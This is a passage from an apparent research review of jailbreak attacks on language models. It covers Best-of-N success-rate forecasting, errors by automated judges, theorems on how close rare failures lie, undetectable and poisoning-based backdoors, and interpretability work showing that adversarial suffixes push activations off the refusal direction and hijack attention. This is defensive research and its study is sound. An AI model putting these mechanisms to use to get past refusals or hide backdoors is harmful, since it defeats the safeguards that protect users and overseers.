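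In tests with three attacks, two language models and two judges, the Beta model's forecasts from 100 tries missed the success rate at 1,000 tries by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, the Beta model predicted 89 percent and the obvious method predicted 77 percent, while the measured rate was 93 percent.

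Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write suffixes succeeded more often than random text changes on the first try, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Rankings based on a single try can therefore mislead anyone who wants to know what a patient attacker can do.

A Beta distribution also replaces the older forecasting method of drawing a straight line through the measured rates on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the older method is statistically unsound, because the points all come from the same tries, so they aren't independent, and some are much more precise than others. The early slope can also differ from the later one. They recommend using most of the tries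 on the requests that seem hardest, because at large N it makes no difference whether an easy request succeeds on 25 or 75 percent of tries.

### Requests that never fail

These forecasts assume that the distribution of p keeps the same shape down to zero, including values too small to measure with a few hundred tries. Biroli (2026) tested this in *Escaping Alignment*, using 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests on two small open models, and disputes that there is a fixed power law. The exponent rose from about 0.1 after two tries to above 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

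Biroli proposes a log-normal distribution instead, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. It contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. When both were fitted to the first 100 variations, the log-normal prediction of the share of requests still unbroken at larger N was off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta prediction was off by 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. Most of these experiments added noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, which requires white-box access, but a smaller test that changed the text showed the same structure.

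If the exponent keeps rising, a power law fitted to early tries makes a model look safer than it is. There were slight signs of this in 2024, when Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate after 10,000. Their forecasts for text were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. With only 400, the hardest request eventually accounts for almost all of the curve's remaining value, after which the curve follows that request's (1 − p)^N. The change came earlier in smaller subsets of the requests.

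Some requests may never produce a failure, however many variations the attacker tries. Under the stricter judging rules in Biroli's experiment, up to 43 of the 400 requests produced no failure in 10,000 variations. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Best-of-N with 100 tries per request, and 38 of 100 requests produced no failure on one of its undefended open models.

Ten thousand refusals in a row aren't enough to tell whether a request's chance of success per try, p, is one in a million or zero. The Beta and log-normal models both assume that p is positive for every request, so their forecast success rates always approach 100 percent as the number of tries grows. If p were zero for a tenth of the requests, the success rate would level off at 90 percent, and a curve fitted to the first few hundred tries could easily fail to show that. Hughes and colleagues wrote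 that Best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request, but their data stop at 10,000 tries, when half of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro had still not succeeded.

### Mistakes by the judge

Repeated tries give the model more chances to fail and the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never fails would seem to fail on 63 percent of requests after 100 tries and on 99 percent after 500. The measured success rate would rise with the number of tries much as it would in a real attack.

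Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, without changing the wording. None of their three judges had found a successful jailbreak on these requests in a single-try test. With 100 tries, the share of requests with a successful jailbreak was 100 percent according to a judge that only looks for typical refusal phrases, 80 percent according to a trained classifier, and 50 percent according to a language model that scored whether the answers were specific and convincing.

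Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that contained words from the request. An informal check by hand put the success rate at about 42 percent, so the simplest judge had roughly doubled it. Repetition still had a real effect, because the model had refused all of the requests when asked once.

People reviewed every flagged answer in the original Best-of-N experiments, so false alarms didn't raise those attack success rates, but they may have lowered them. A false alarm usually ended the search on that request. After reviewers rejected the answer, the request counted as unbroken, even if a later try would have worked. Hughes and colleagues attribute the apparent plateau of some models at large N to this.

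Later studies have often relied on automated judges alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models. In one comparison of several attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

As a remedy, it recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. The number needed depends on the judge. In a blind check of the answers in Biroli's experiment, people agreed with 14 percent of one judge's flags and 79 percent of another's. If mistakes were independent, two flagged answers from the better judge would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one real failure, while the worse judge would need 20 to reach 95 percent. These probabilities are too high, because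 a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request will probably wrongly flag similar ones.

### Random tries, guided search and ordinary use

A request can be easy to break with random changes even though failures almost never occur in ordinary use. Suppose that the cooking assistant receives a million messages a day, that one of them is about chess, and that it answers a chess question by mistake once in 1,000 times. The probability of failure in ordinary use is then one in a billion per message, and the operator should expect one failure every 2.7 years. Someone who sends 1,000 variations of a chess question in one afternoon has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The failure rate among these variations is a million times the rate in ordinary traffic because ordinary users rarely ask about chess.

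Random changes are of little use when p is extremely small. In the earlier example, where the assistant gives the wanted opening once in 10^12 tries, 10,000 random tries would almost certainly fail, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient needed about 140,000 evaluations to raise the probability above one half. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N doesn't describe a guided search like this, because p changes during the search, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts. Forecasts based on random tries can therefore greatly underestimate what a guided search would achieve.

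An attacker doesn't always need a model's weights to compute gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports a 100 percent success rate on a range of models using random search guided only by the model's output probabilities.

Best-of-N requires a new search for every request, and the prompt it finds applies only to that request and often won't work a second time. A universal suffix takes more effort to find, but each new request may then need only one try.

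Some developers now report the success rate of single attempts separately from whether any attempt succeeded. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search found at least one failure in most test scenarios outside biology and chemistry.

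## Noisy images and mixed behaviours: why a rare failure can be close

Greedy Coordinate Gradient adds a few tokens to an ordinary request, and Best-of-N changes the request's surface form. Either can succeed only if a failure is close enough to the request for such changes to reach it. Two mathematical results, one about images and one about language models, suggest that rare failures can be close. In both, making failures enormously rarer moves the nearest one only a little further away.

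### The distance to an error in a noisy image

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) whether it is surprising that tiny changes fool image classifiers, given how often the same classifiers mislabel images with random noise. An image is a list of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The noise adds an independent random value to each number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the share of noisy versions of an image that the classifier mislabels, and d is the straight-line distance from the clean image to the nearest error.

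Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat. Noise parallel to the boundary doesn't bring the image any closer to it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single bell-curve value with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier errs when this value exceeds d, which gives

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ^(−1)(μ),

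where Φ(t) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below t, and Φ^(−1) is the inverse of that function.

Ford and colleagues work through the case of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent. Φ^(−1)(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise adds up over all n numbers to a typical length of σ√n, which is 0.17 in three dimensions but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures. Random noise of that length causes an error once in a hundred tries, but a change about 24 times smaller causes one if it is in the right direction. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 0.23 alters each colour value by about one of its 256 levels.

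The same formula gives the distances for much lower error rates.

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error | As a share of the typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 0.23 | 4% |
| 10^(−6) | 0.48 | 9% |
| 10^(−10) | 0.64 | 11% |
| 10^(−15) | 0.79 | 14% |
| 10^(−30) | 1.15 | 21% |

At an error rate of 10^(−10), the nearest error is less than three times as far away as at 1 percent. This is because the tail of a bell curve falls off roughly as exp(−d²/2σ²), so the distance d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/μ, where μ is the error rate. With much heavier noise, σ = 0.6, Ford and colleagues calculate that the error rate would have to be below 10^(−15) for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, another standard collection, even changes of length 5 are hardly visible.

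### When the boundary is not flat

Real networks have curved boundaries, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, holds for error regions of any shape. If noisy versions of an image fall into the region with probability μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error is at most −σΦ^(−1)(μ). This is the distance in the flat case, so no error region with the same probability can be further from the typical noisy image than one with a flat boundary.

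The full theorem also covers distances other than the median. For any distance r, at least a share Φ(Φ^(−1)(μ) + r/σ) of the noisy images lie within r of an error. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate μ of 10^(−10), at least half of them are within 0.64 of an error and at least 99 percent are within 0.87.

However, the inequality measures distance from the noisy images, not the clean one. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly the images more than 5.71 away from a particular clean image. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 nearly always has a length between 5.3 and 5.8, so about 1 percent of the noisy versions are errors and nearly all the others are within 0.4 of an error. The clean image is 5.71 away from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance in the flat case. Mathematics alone therefore doesn't determine how close errors are to clean images.

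Ford and colleagues measured this on several networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1 percent of noisy versions, then used a gradient-based search to look for the error nearest the clean picture. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to the error found was close to the flat-boundary formula's prediction for most pictures. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy versions of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024.

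These distances are upper limits, because the search may miss closer errors. The network that departed most from the formula had been trained on adversarial pictures, and its errors were further away than predicted. The connection did not hold at all for a network that read handwritten digits. After similar training, it resisted small chosen changes but read only 78 percent of noisy digits correctly, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but leaves the boundary far from flat.

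We also can't use the formula to infer the distance to the nearest error from a low failure rate in ordinary use. People rarely send pictures with this kind of noise, so a classifier could have a natural probability of failure of 10^(−10) and still mislabel 1 percent of noisy pictures. The lower rows of the table are also extrapolations, since the networks had much higher error rates. Even after training on noisy pictures with σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 22.5 percent of new pictures with that noise.

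### Counting changed tokens

Tokens can't change slightly, so the natural distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) uses a counterpart of the isoperimetric argument for such distances. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, state it as follows. If chance fills each of n positions independently, and a set of failures has probability p, then all but a share δ of the inputs lie within

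O(√(n × ln(1/(pδ))))

changes of a failure, where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor.

With the constants from a standard proof, at least half of all inputs lie within √(n ln(1/p)/2) + √(n ln(2)/2) token changes of a failure, where n is the input length in tokens and p is the failure probability. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a failure probability of 10^(−10), that is about 126 changes, or an eighth of the text. For 20-token suffixes of which one in 10^30 works, it is 29 changes, which is more than the number of tokens in the suffix, so the theorem gives no information about the example from the start of the report.

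The independence assumption is another obstacle. It holds for suffixes drawn uniformly at random, but in ordinary text each word depends heavily on the ones before it, so a theorem about prompts that people might write needs a different assumption.

### A model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, measure distance by the length of the prompt needed to cause a failure. They write the probability that a language model assigns to a text as a weighted average of two parts,

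P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything. The parts might correspond to different sources in the training data, such as polite and insulting websites. Safety training makes α small.

A prompt changes these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad part against the good part are

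[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Each sentence that is more typical of the bad part multiplies the odds of that part. If the log-odds start at about −log(1/α) and rise by β per sentence, the two parts have equal weight after about log(1/α)/β sentences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cooking assistant that declines chess questions has a part with weight 10^(−9) that would discuss chess, and that each sentence in the style of a chess column is 100 times as probable under this part as under the rest. The odds in favour of the chess part are 1 to 10 after four such sentences, 10 to 1 after five, and 1,000 to 1 after six. If its weight were 10^(−18), the odds would be even after nine sentences and 100 to 1 after ten. Making the behaviour a billion times rarer therefore adds four or five sentences to the prompt needed to produce it.

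The theorem itself uses a score between −1 and +1 for how well each sentence behaves. It requires that the bad part's average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also requires that, in text drawn from the bad part, each further sentence favours that part by more than β on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under P₋ and P₊. For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt of

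(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. The terms log(1/ε) and log 4 pay for the extra text that reduces the remaining influence of the good part. With the invented numbers and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough.

The proof is that prompts drawn from the bad part favour it by more than β per sentence on average, so at least one prompt must do so. Wolf and colleagues also prove that, if there is a limit on how much the ratios vary, most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad part work.

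In this mathematical model, some common safeguards only lengthen the required adversarial prompt. If the operator samples N answers and shows the user the best-behaved one, the required length grows by log(N)/β sentences. In the chess example, sampling a thousand answers adds one and a half sentences. A standing instruction to behave well is evidence for the good part, and the prompt needed to outweigh it grows in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the language model's own well-behaved replies have the same effect.

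### How well the mixture describes real models

Nobody knows how to extract the bad part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show an undesirable trait, such as being disagreeable, and used it as a stand-in. They then prompted the original model with text written by the copy. The original's behaviour moved towards the copy's as the prompt grew longer. The change came after about three sentences, close to their estimate of log(1/α)/β. Adding the model's default instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

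Across these experiments, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which corresponds to weights α between about 10^(−8) and 10^(−13), and β at 5 to 20. For the version of the model without safety training, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would cancel some of the protection.

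The estimates are rough because the copy is not a component of the original model, and because they come partly from fitting a curve to an upper bound that may not be tight.

Writing a model as a mixture assumes little, since any probability distribution can be split into two parts. The theorem's stronger assumptions are that the bad part stays bad after every prompt, and that text drawn from it keeps adding evidence however long the prompt becomes. Training could break these conditions without reducing α. For example, if the assistant learned to refuse after any long passage of chess prose, there might be no part that kept discussing chess after such a passage, and the theorem would no longer apply.

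Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested whether the Bayesian account also describes how a model's predictions improve as its prompt contains more examples of a task. They trained small models on artificial text from five known sources and compared a formula based on Bayes' rule with a power law and two other curves. All four fitted the complete data almost equally well. When they fitted the formulas to only the first 5 percent of each curve, the Bayesian one predicted the rest best, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. This is modest support, because a model could follow such a curve without doing anything like Bayesian updating.

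They also applied the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the initial weight of the unwanted behaviour but not the model's ability to pick it up again from examples. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' view that the bad part becomes rarer but remains in the model.

Neither study explains why gibberish works. The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' proof are sentences typical of the bad part, so they should read like ordinary prose. A meaningless suffix could also have a high ratio of P₋ to P₊, but the theorem doesn't predict that it would.

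### Close failures that are hard to find

These theorems show that a failure exists nearby, but an attacker still has to find it. Two hypothetical models, each with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, illustrate the difference. Both fail on only about one 20-token suffix in 10^30.

The first model fails when all 20 tokens of the suffix come from a particular list of 1,000. A random token is on the list with probability 1/32, so a random suffix works with probability (1/32)^20, or about 10^(−30). A typical suffix contains at most one listed token, so an attacker has to replace nearly all of it. But if the loss falls a little with each listed token, the attacker can work through the positions one at a time, using about 32 random tries for each, or 640 in total.

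The other model fails when the suffix begins with a particular seven-token password. This failure is slightly rarer, with a probability of about 10^(−31.5), but changing at most seven tokens would make any suffix work. If six correct tokens have no more effect than none, the attacker learns nothing from a wrong guess and needs about 10^31 tries.

Both models have more than 10^58 failing suffixes. The model with the password has closer failures, yet finding one takes vastly more work because no slope in the loss leads to it. Closeness matters when an attacker must leave most of the input unchanged, as with a picture that must still look the same. An attacker who can rewrite the whole suffix depends much more on the slope.

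Etesami and colleagues give an algorithm that finds nearby failures using only whether each input it tries is a failure. An earlier algorithm, in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), worked only when failures were much more common. The newer algorithm still needs time that grows as a power of 1/p, so it is impractical at p = 10^(−30). They also prove that a method that chooses all its inputs in advance can need exponentially many.

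### A failure behind a cryptographic check

An attacker with white-box access might read the password from the model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest developer can prevent this. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company secretly adds a backdoor that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few details.

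In their first, simple version, the company divides the numbers in an application into groups, say 100, and secretly lists "odd" or "even" for each group. The backdoor opens if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches the list. For any given application, a randomly chosen list matches with probability 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). Yet anyone who knows the list can open the backdoor by changing the sign of one number in each group that doesn't match, which takes at most 100 changes and 50 on average. If only 99 groups match, the classifier still gives the same answer as one without the backdoor. But the list is part of the network, so someone who examines the weights can find and use it.

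The stronger version replaces the list with a digital signature. A private key produces signatures and a public key checks them, and knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. The network contains only the public key. It treats one part of the input as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. If signatures are n bits long, every input is at most n + 1 bits away from one that triggers the backdoor.

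Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if nobody can forge signatures, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, except with negligible probability. This holds even for someone who has all the weights. Any swap that Greedy Coordinate Gradient tries leaves the signature invalid and the backdoor closed, so the loss doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to opening it, and the search can only guess. Seeing inputs that other people have used to open the backdoor doesn't help either.

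An extensive search that finds no failures therefore does not prove that none are close. But someone built this backdoor into the network on purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast it with the adversarial examples that arise in normal training, which anyone can potentially exploit.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to think that training on labelled examples doesn't produce such protection. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training makes the model follow a secret rule on new inputs, then the training procedure has learned that rule from examples. The attacker therefore can't use labels to implant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

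Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one position in a sequence of 16 numbers, the models applied it to new sequences with 86 to 94 percent accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, accuracy on new sequences was 50 or 51 percent, no better than chance. The models still reached 82 to 87 percent accuracy on the training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

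This doesn't rule out passwords, which a model can easily learn from examples. Kaneko's theorem applies to someone who already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, so it doesn't cover finding the first one. In an experiment that does bear on this, Kaneko trained models to give a fixed response whenever a text contained all of a set of secret strings, then ran an existing search method that knew the response but not the strings. With up to eight strings, the search produced examples good enough for a second model to learn the rule, but with ten, most runs failed. Training had evidently left a slope that the search could follow towards the simpler triggers, although with a natural failure there may be no known response to search for.

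A search can also fail because its method can't detect the slope, or gradient. Several published defences for image classifiers made the gradients vanish, which hid most errors from standard searches without removing them. Ford and colleagues tested these classifiers with random noise, which needs no gradient, and found that they did no better than undefended ones.

The loss fell steadily in Zou and colleagues' experiments on chatbots, which is direct evidence of a slope. One possible reason is that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activations, and a suffix can shift the activations along that direction a little at a time.

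## Measurements inside models of why one suffix works on many requests

Zou and colleagues found a universal suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat that worked on most new requests, even though it was unrelated to their subjects. The suffix therefore probably interfered with something the model does whenever it refuses. Researchers have since looked for this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

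### The refusal direction

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that each layer updates and passes to the next. A step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation of the last token can reflect the whole prompt. The model generates the first word of its answer from that activation.

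Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chatbots with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For a given layer and token position, they averaged the activations over 128 instructions of each kind and took the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

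The vector r points from the typical harmless instruction to the typical harmful one. There is a separate r for each layer and each position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. Arditi and colleagues tested them all on a separate set of instructions and chose as the refusal direction the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour little.

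They tested it with two interventions. In the first, they removed the component of every activation along r, and models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer of them. In the second, they added r to the activations on harmless instructions, and the models began refusing those too. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because removing r reduced refusals and adding it increased them, the direction helps to cause refusals and doesn't merely accompany them.

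The refusal direction isn't the only cause of refusal, however. With it removed, Llama-2-7B answered 79.9 percent of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6 percent with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety rules.

Arditi and colleagues also measured how an adversarial suffix changes a model's activation along the refusal direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 requests that it normally refuses, each alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. For the requests alone, the last token's activation pointed strongly along the refusal direction. The random string hardly changed this, but the adversarial suffix reduced the activation along that direction to about the level of harmless instructions.

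Attention consists of many parallel units called heads. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew on the text of the request. When the suffix was present, they drew more on the suffix and less on the request, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on one small model.

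They also say that the meaning of the direction is unclear. It comes from comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it could represent harm or danger instead of a decision to refuse. Later measurements suggest that models represent harm and refusal separately. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in the open model GPT-OSS. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the cosine between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was no larger than 0.10 at any layer. A suffix might therefore prevent a refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

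### Which suffixes work on other requests

In a much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested whether movement along the refusal direction predicts a suffix's success. On each of four open chatbots, they ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient 100 times for each of 100 requests, using different random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't optimised for, or 990,000 combinations per model. A language model labelled the answers, and in a check its labels matched human judgments 98.65 percent of the time.

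Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

One might expect a suffix to work best on requests that resemble its own. Ball and colleagues measured the similarity of two requests in two ways, with the chatbot's own activations and with a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. They also defined three quantities based on the refusal direction:

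- Refusal connectivity is how far the activation of a request, without a suffix, already lies along the refusal direction. They compute it as the dot product of the activation and r, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
- Suffix push is how much this dot product falls when the suffix is added.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all directions at right angles to r.

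Suppose the cooking assistant's activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) on chess questions, which it declines, and (1, 3) on recipe questions. The refusal direction is then the difference, (4, 0). A chess question with the activation (6, 2) has a refusal connectivity of 6 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 24. If a suffix moves the activation to (2, 5), the dot product falls to 8. The suffix push is 24 − 8 = 16, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

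Ball and colleagues estimated how each quantity changes the odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Their statistical model allowed for some requests being easier than others and some suffixes being stronger. The table converts their coefficients into the number by which the odds are multiplied when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. Each quantity is considered separately, and similarity is measured with the chatbot's own activations.

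| Quantity | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two requests | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Refusal connectivity | no clear effect | 0.2 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Suffix push | 13 | 18 | 35 | 3.6 |
| Orthogonal shift | 4.2 | 1.1 | 13 | 2.9 |

Suffix push was the best predictor of success on all four models. Similarity of meaning explained at most 4.8 percent of the variation in success, and almost none on Vicuna. It explained even less when measured with the separate sentence model.

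When Ball and colleagues put the three refusal-based quantities into one statistical model, the quantities together explained 69 percent of the variation on Qwen, 59 percent on Llama 2, 50 percent on Vicuna and 19 percent on Llama 3.2. Suffix push remained the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. Higher connectivity now made success clearly less likely on Qwen and Llama 2 as well. This makes sense because a request that starts further along the refusal direction needs a larger push to reach the same point. The effect of orthogonal shift was small and differed in sign between models.

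These are correlations, and the researchers measured the push after the model had read the suffix, shortly before it began to answer, so something else could cause both a large push and a successful attack. A causal role is plausible because Arditi and colleagues changed refusals by changing the same direction. Ball and colleagues tested this more directly by having a language model reword each request in ten ways. Suffixes worked slightly less often on versions that lay further along the refusal direction, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. These correlations have the expected sign but are weak, and rewording a request changes other things too.

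### The last positions before the answer

Suffix push measures how far a suffix moves an activation, but not the mechanism behind the movement. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this mechanism in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They generated about 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for one request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

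Just before answering, a chatbot reads a few fixed markers that end the user's turn and open its own. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these markers in 1,000 successful combinations of request and suffix, almost every attack failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text, such as the first words of the answer, made an attack fail only occasionally.

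They also did the reverse with 300 pairs, each made up of a successful and a failed attack on the same request. When they copied the attention output at the markers from the successful run into the failed one, the model usually complied. The information that a suffix passes to these few positions is therefore necessary for nearly all the attacks and usually sufficient.

To measure how much a suffix controls these positions, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens. If c is the suffix's total contribution to the last marker and y is the sum of all contributions, the suffix's dominance is

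(c · y) / (y · y),

where the dots stand for dot products. The dominance scores of all parts of the text add up to 1. If the total is (4, 0), for example, and the suffix contributes (3, 1) while the request contributes (1, −1), then the suffix has a dominance of 0.75 and the request 0.25.

The suffixes from the search had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten demands to comply. With these suffixes, the request's own contribution almost disappeared. Among 350 suffixes, those with higher dominance tended to work on more requests, and the most universal all had exceptionally high dominance. The rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, where it was among the strongest, and there was no correlation in the first and last layers.

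The relationship also held when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at cases where the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of a successful attack. Still, a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

For a more direct test, they weakened the effect itself. Among the connections from the user's text to the markers, they reduced the 1 percent with the highest attention to a tenth of their strength. The success rate on a collection of attacks fell from about 60 percent to 9 percent on Gemma, 16 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general tests of ability fell by about two percentage points or less. The suffixes had been optimised for the unmodified models, so the result confirms how those suffixes work but is little evidence of what a new search against the modified models would find.

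These results suggest that one suffix can have much the same effect whatever the request is about because the last positions may receive little information from the request. The model can still answer the right question because it can attend to the request directly as it generates each word. This also fits Arditi and colleagues' findings, since heads that attend to the suffix instead of the request receive less of the information that would lead them to signal a refusal.

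### Safety training and the first words of an answer

Ben-Tov and colleagues relate their findings to the argument by Qi and colleagues (2025) that current safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model trained this way has learned to open with a refusal after certain requests, but has learned much less about how to continue an answer that starts differently. Since refusals to very different requests begin with nearly the same words, one suffix that prevents this opening could work on many of them. The argument would also explain why Greedy Coordinate Gradient can succeed with a loss computed only on the answer's opening phrase.

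The copying experiment partly supports this account. Extending the copied section from the markers into the answer increased the success rate slightly, and most of this gain came within the first few tokens. The attack's success depends largely on what happens around the start of the answer.

However, Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that a suffix does more than change the opening of the response. When they wrote an agreeable first phrase for the model and let it continue, many suffixes still raised the success rate compared with meaningless text of the same kind. This should not have happened if the suffix mattered only for the opening. Blocking attention from the suffix to the markers still stopped most of these attacks.

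An agreeable opening doesn't guarantee a relevant answer either, as the Qwen models that wrote about Marvel characters show. The account by Qi and colleagues explains how an attack can get past a refusal, but it isn't enough to explain what the model writes next.

### Thin safety training or learned features

If universal suffixes exist because safety training is thin, better training should remove them. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *AnchorRep*, based on a defence they developed. They add a small set of trainable weights to a chatbot and train them to make its activations on harmful requests less similar to those of a second, unchanged model. The training also pulls these activations towards the chatbot's refusal direction and penalises changes to its answers on ordinary prompts. It uses 30 harmful requests and no adversarial suffixes.

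They designed the defence against suffixes found on other models, but also tested whether suffixes still worked across requests. They took 15 suffixes from five source models and tried each on 29 requests it wasn't optimised for. On the open model Mistral-7B, the success rate fell from 51.3 percent before the extra training to 1.8 percent after it, or from about 223 to 8 of the 435 combinations. Before the training, suffixes worked about as well on other categories of request as on their own, which agrees with the weak effect of similarity that Ball and colleagues found.

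The same kind of test had a success rate of 5.3 percent on undefended Qwen-1.5-14B and less than 1 percent on undefended Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that universality results from insufficient safety training and is not a fundamental property of this type of model.

The result for Vicuna doesn't fit this conclusion well. When they searched for a separate suffix for each request, they succeeded on 86 percent of requests to Vicuna, the highest rate among their five models. Its safety training is therefore unlikely to be thorough, yet suffixes made for other requests seemed not to work on it. Zou and colleagues had also found that a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on nearly all new requests to Vicuna-7B. The 15 suffixes were each optimised for a single request, and most of them probably came from other models, so their failure doesn't show that no universal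 suffix works on Vicuna.

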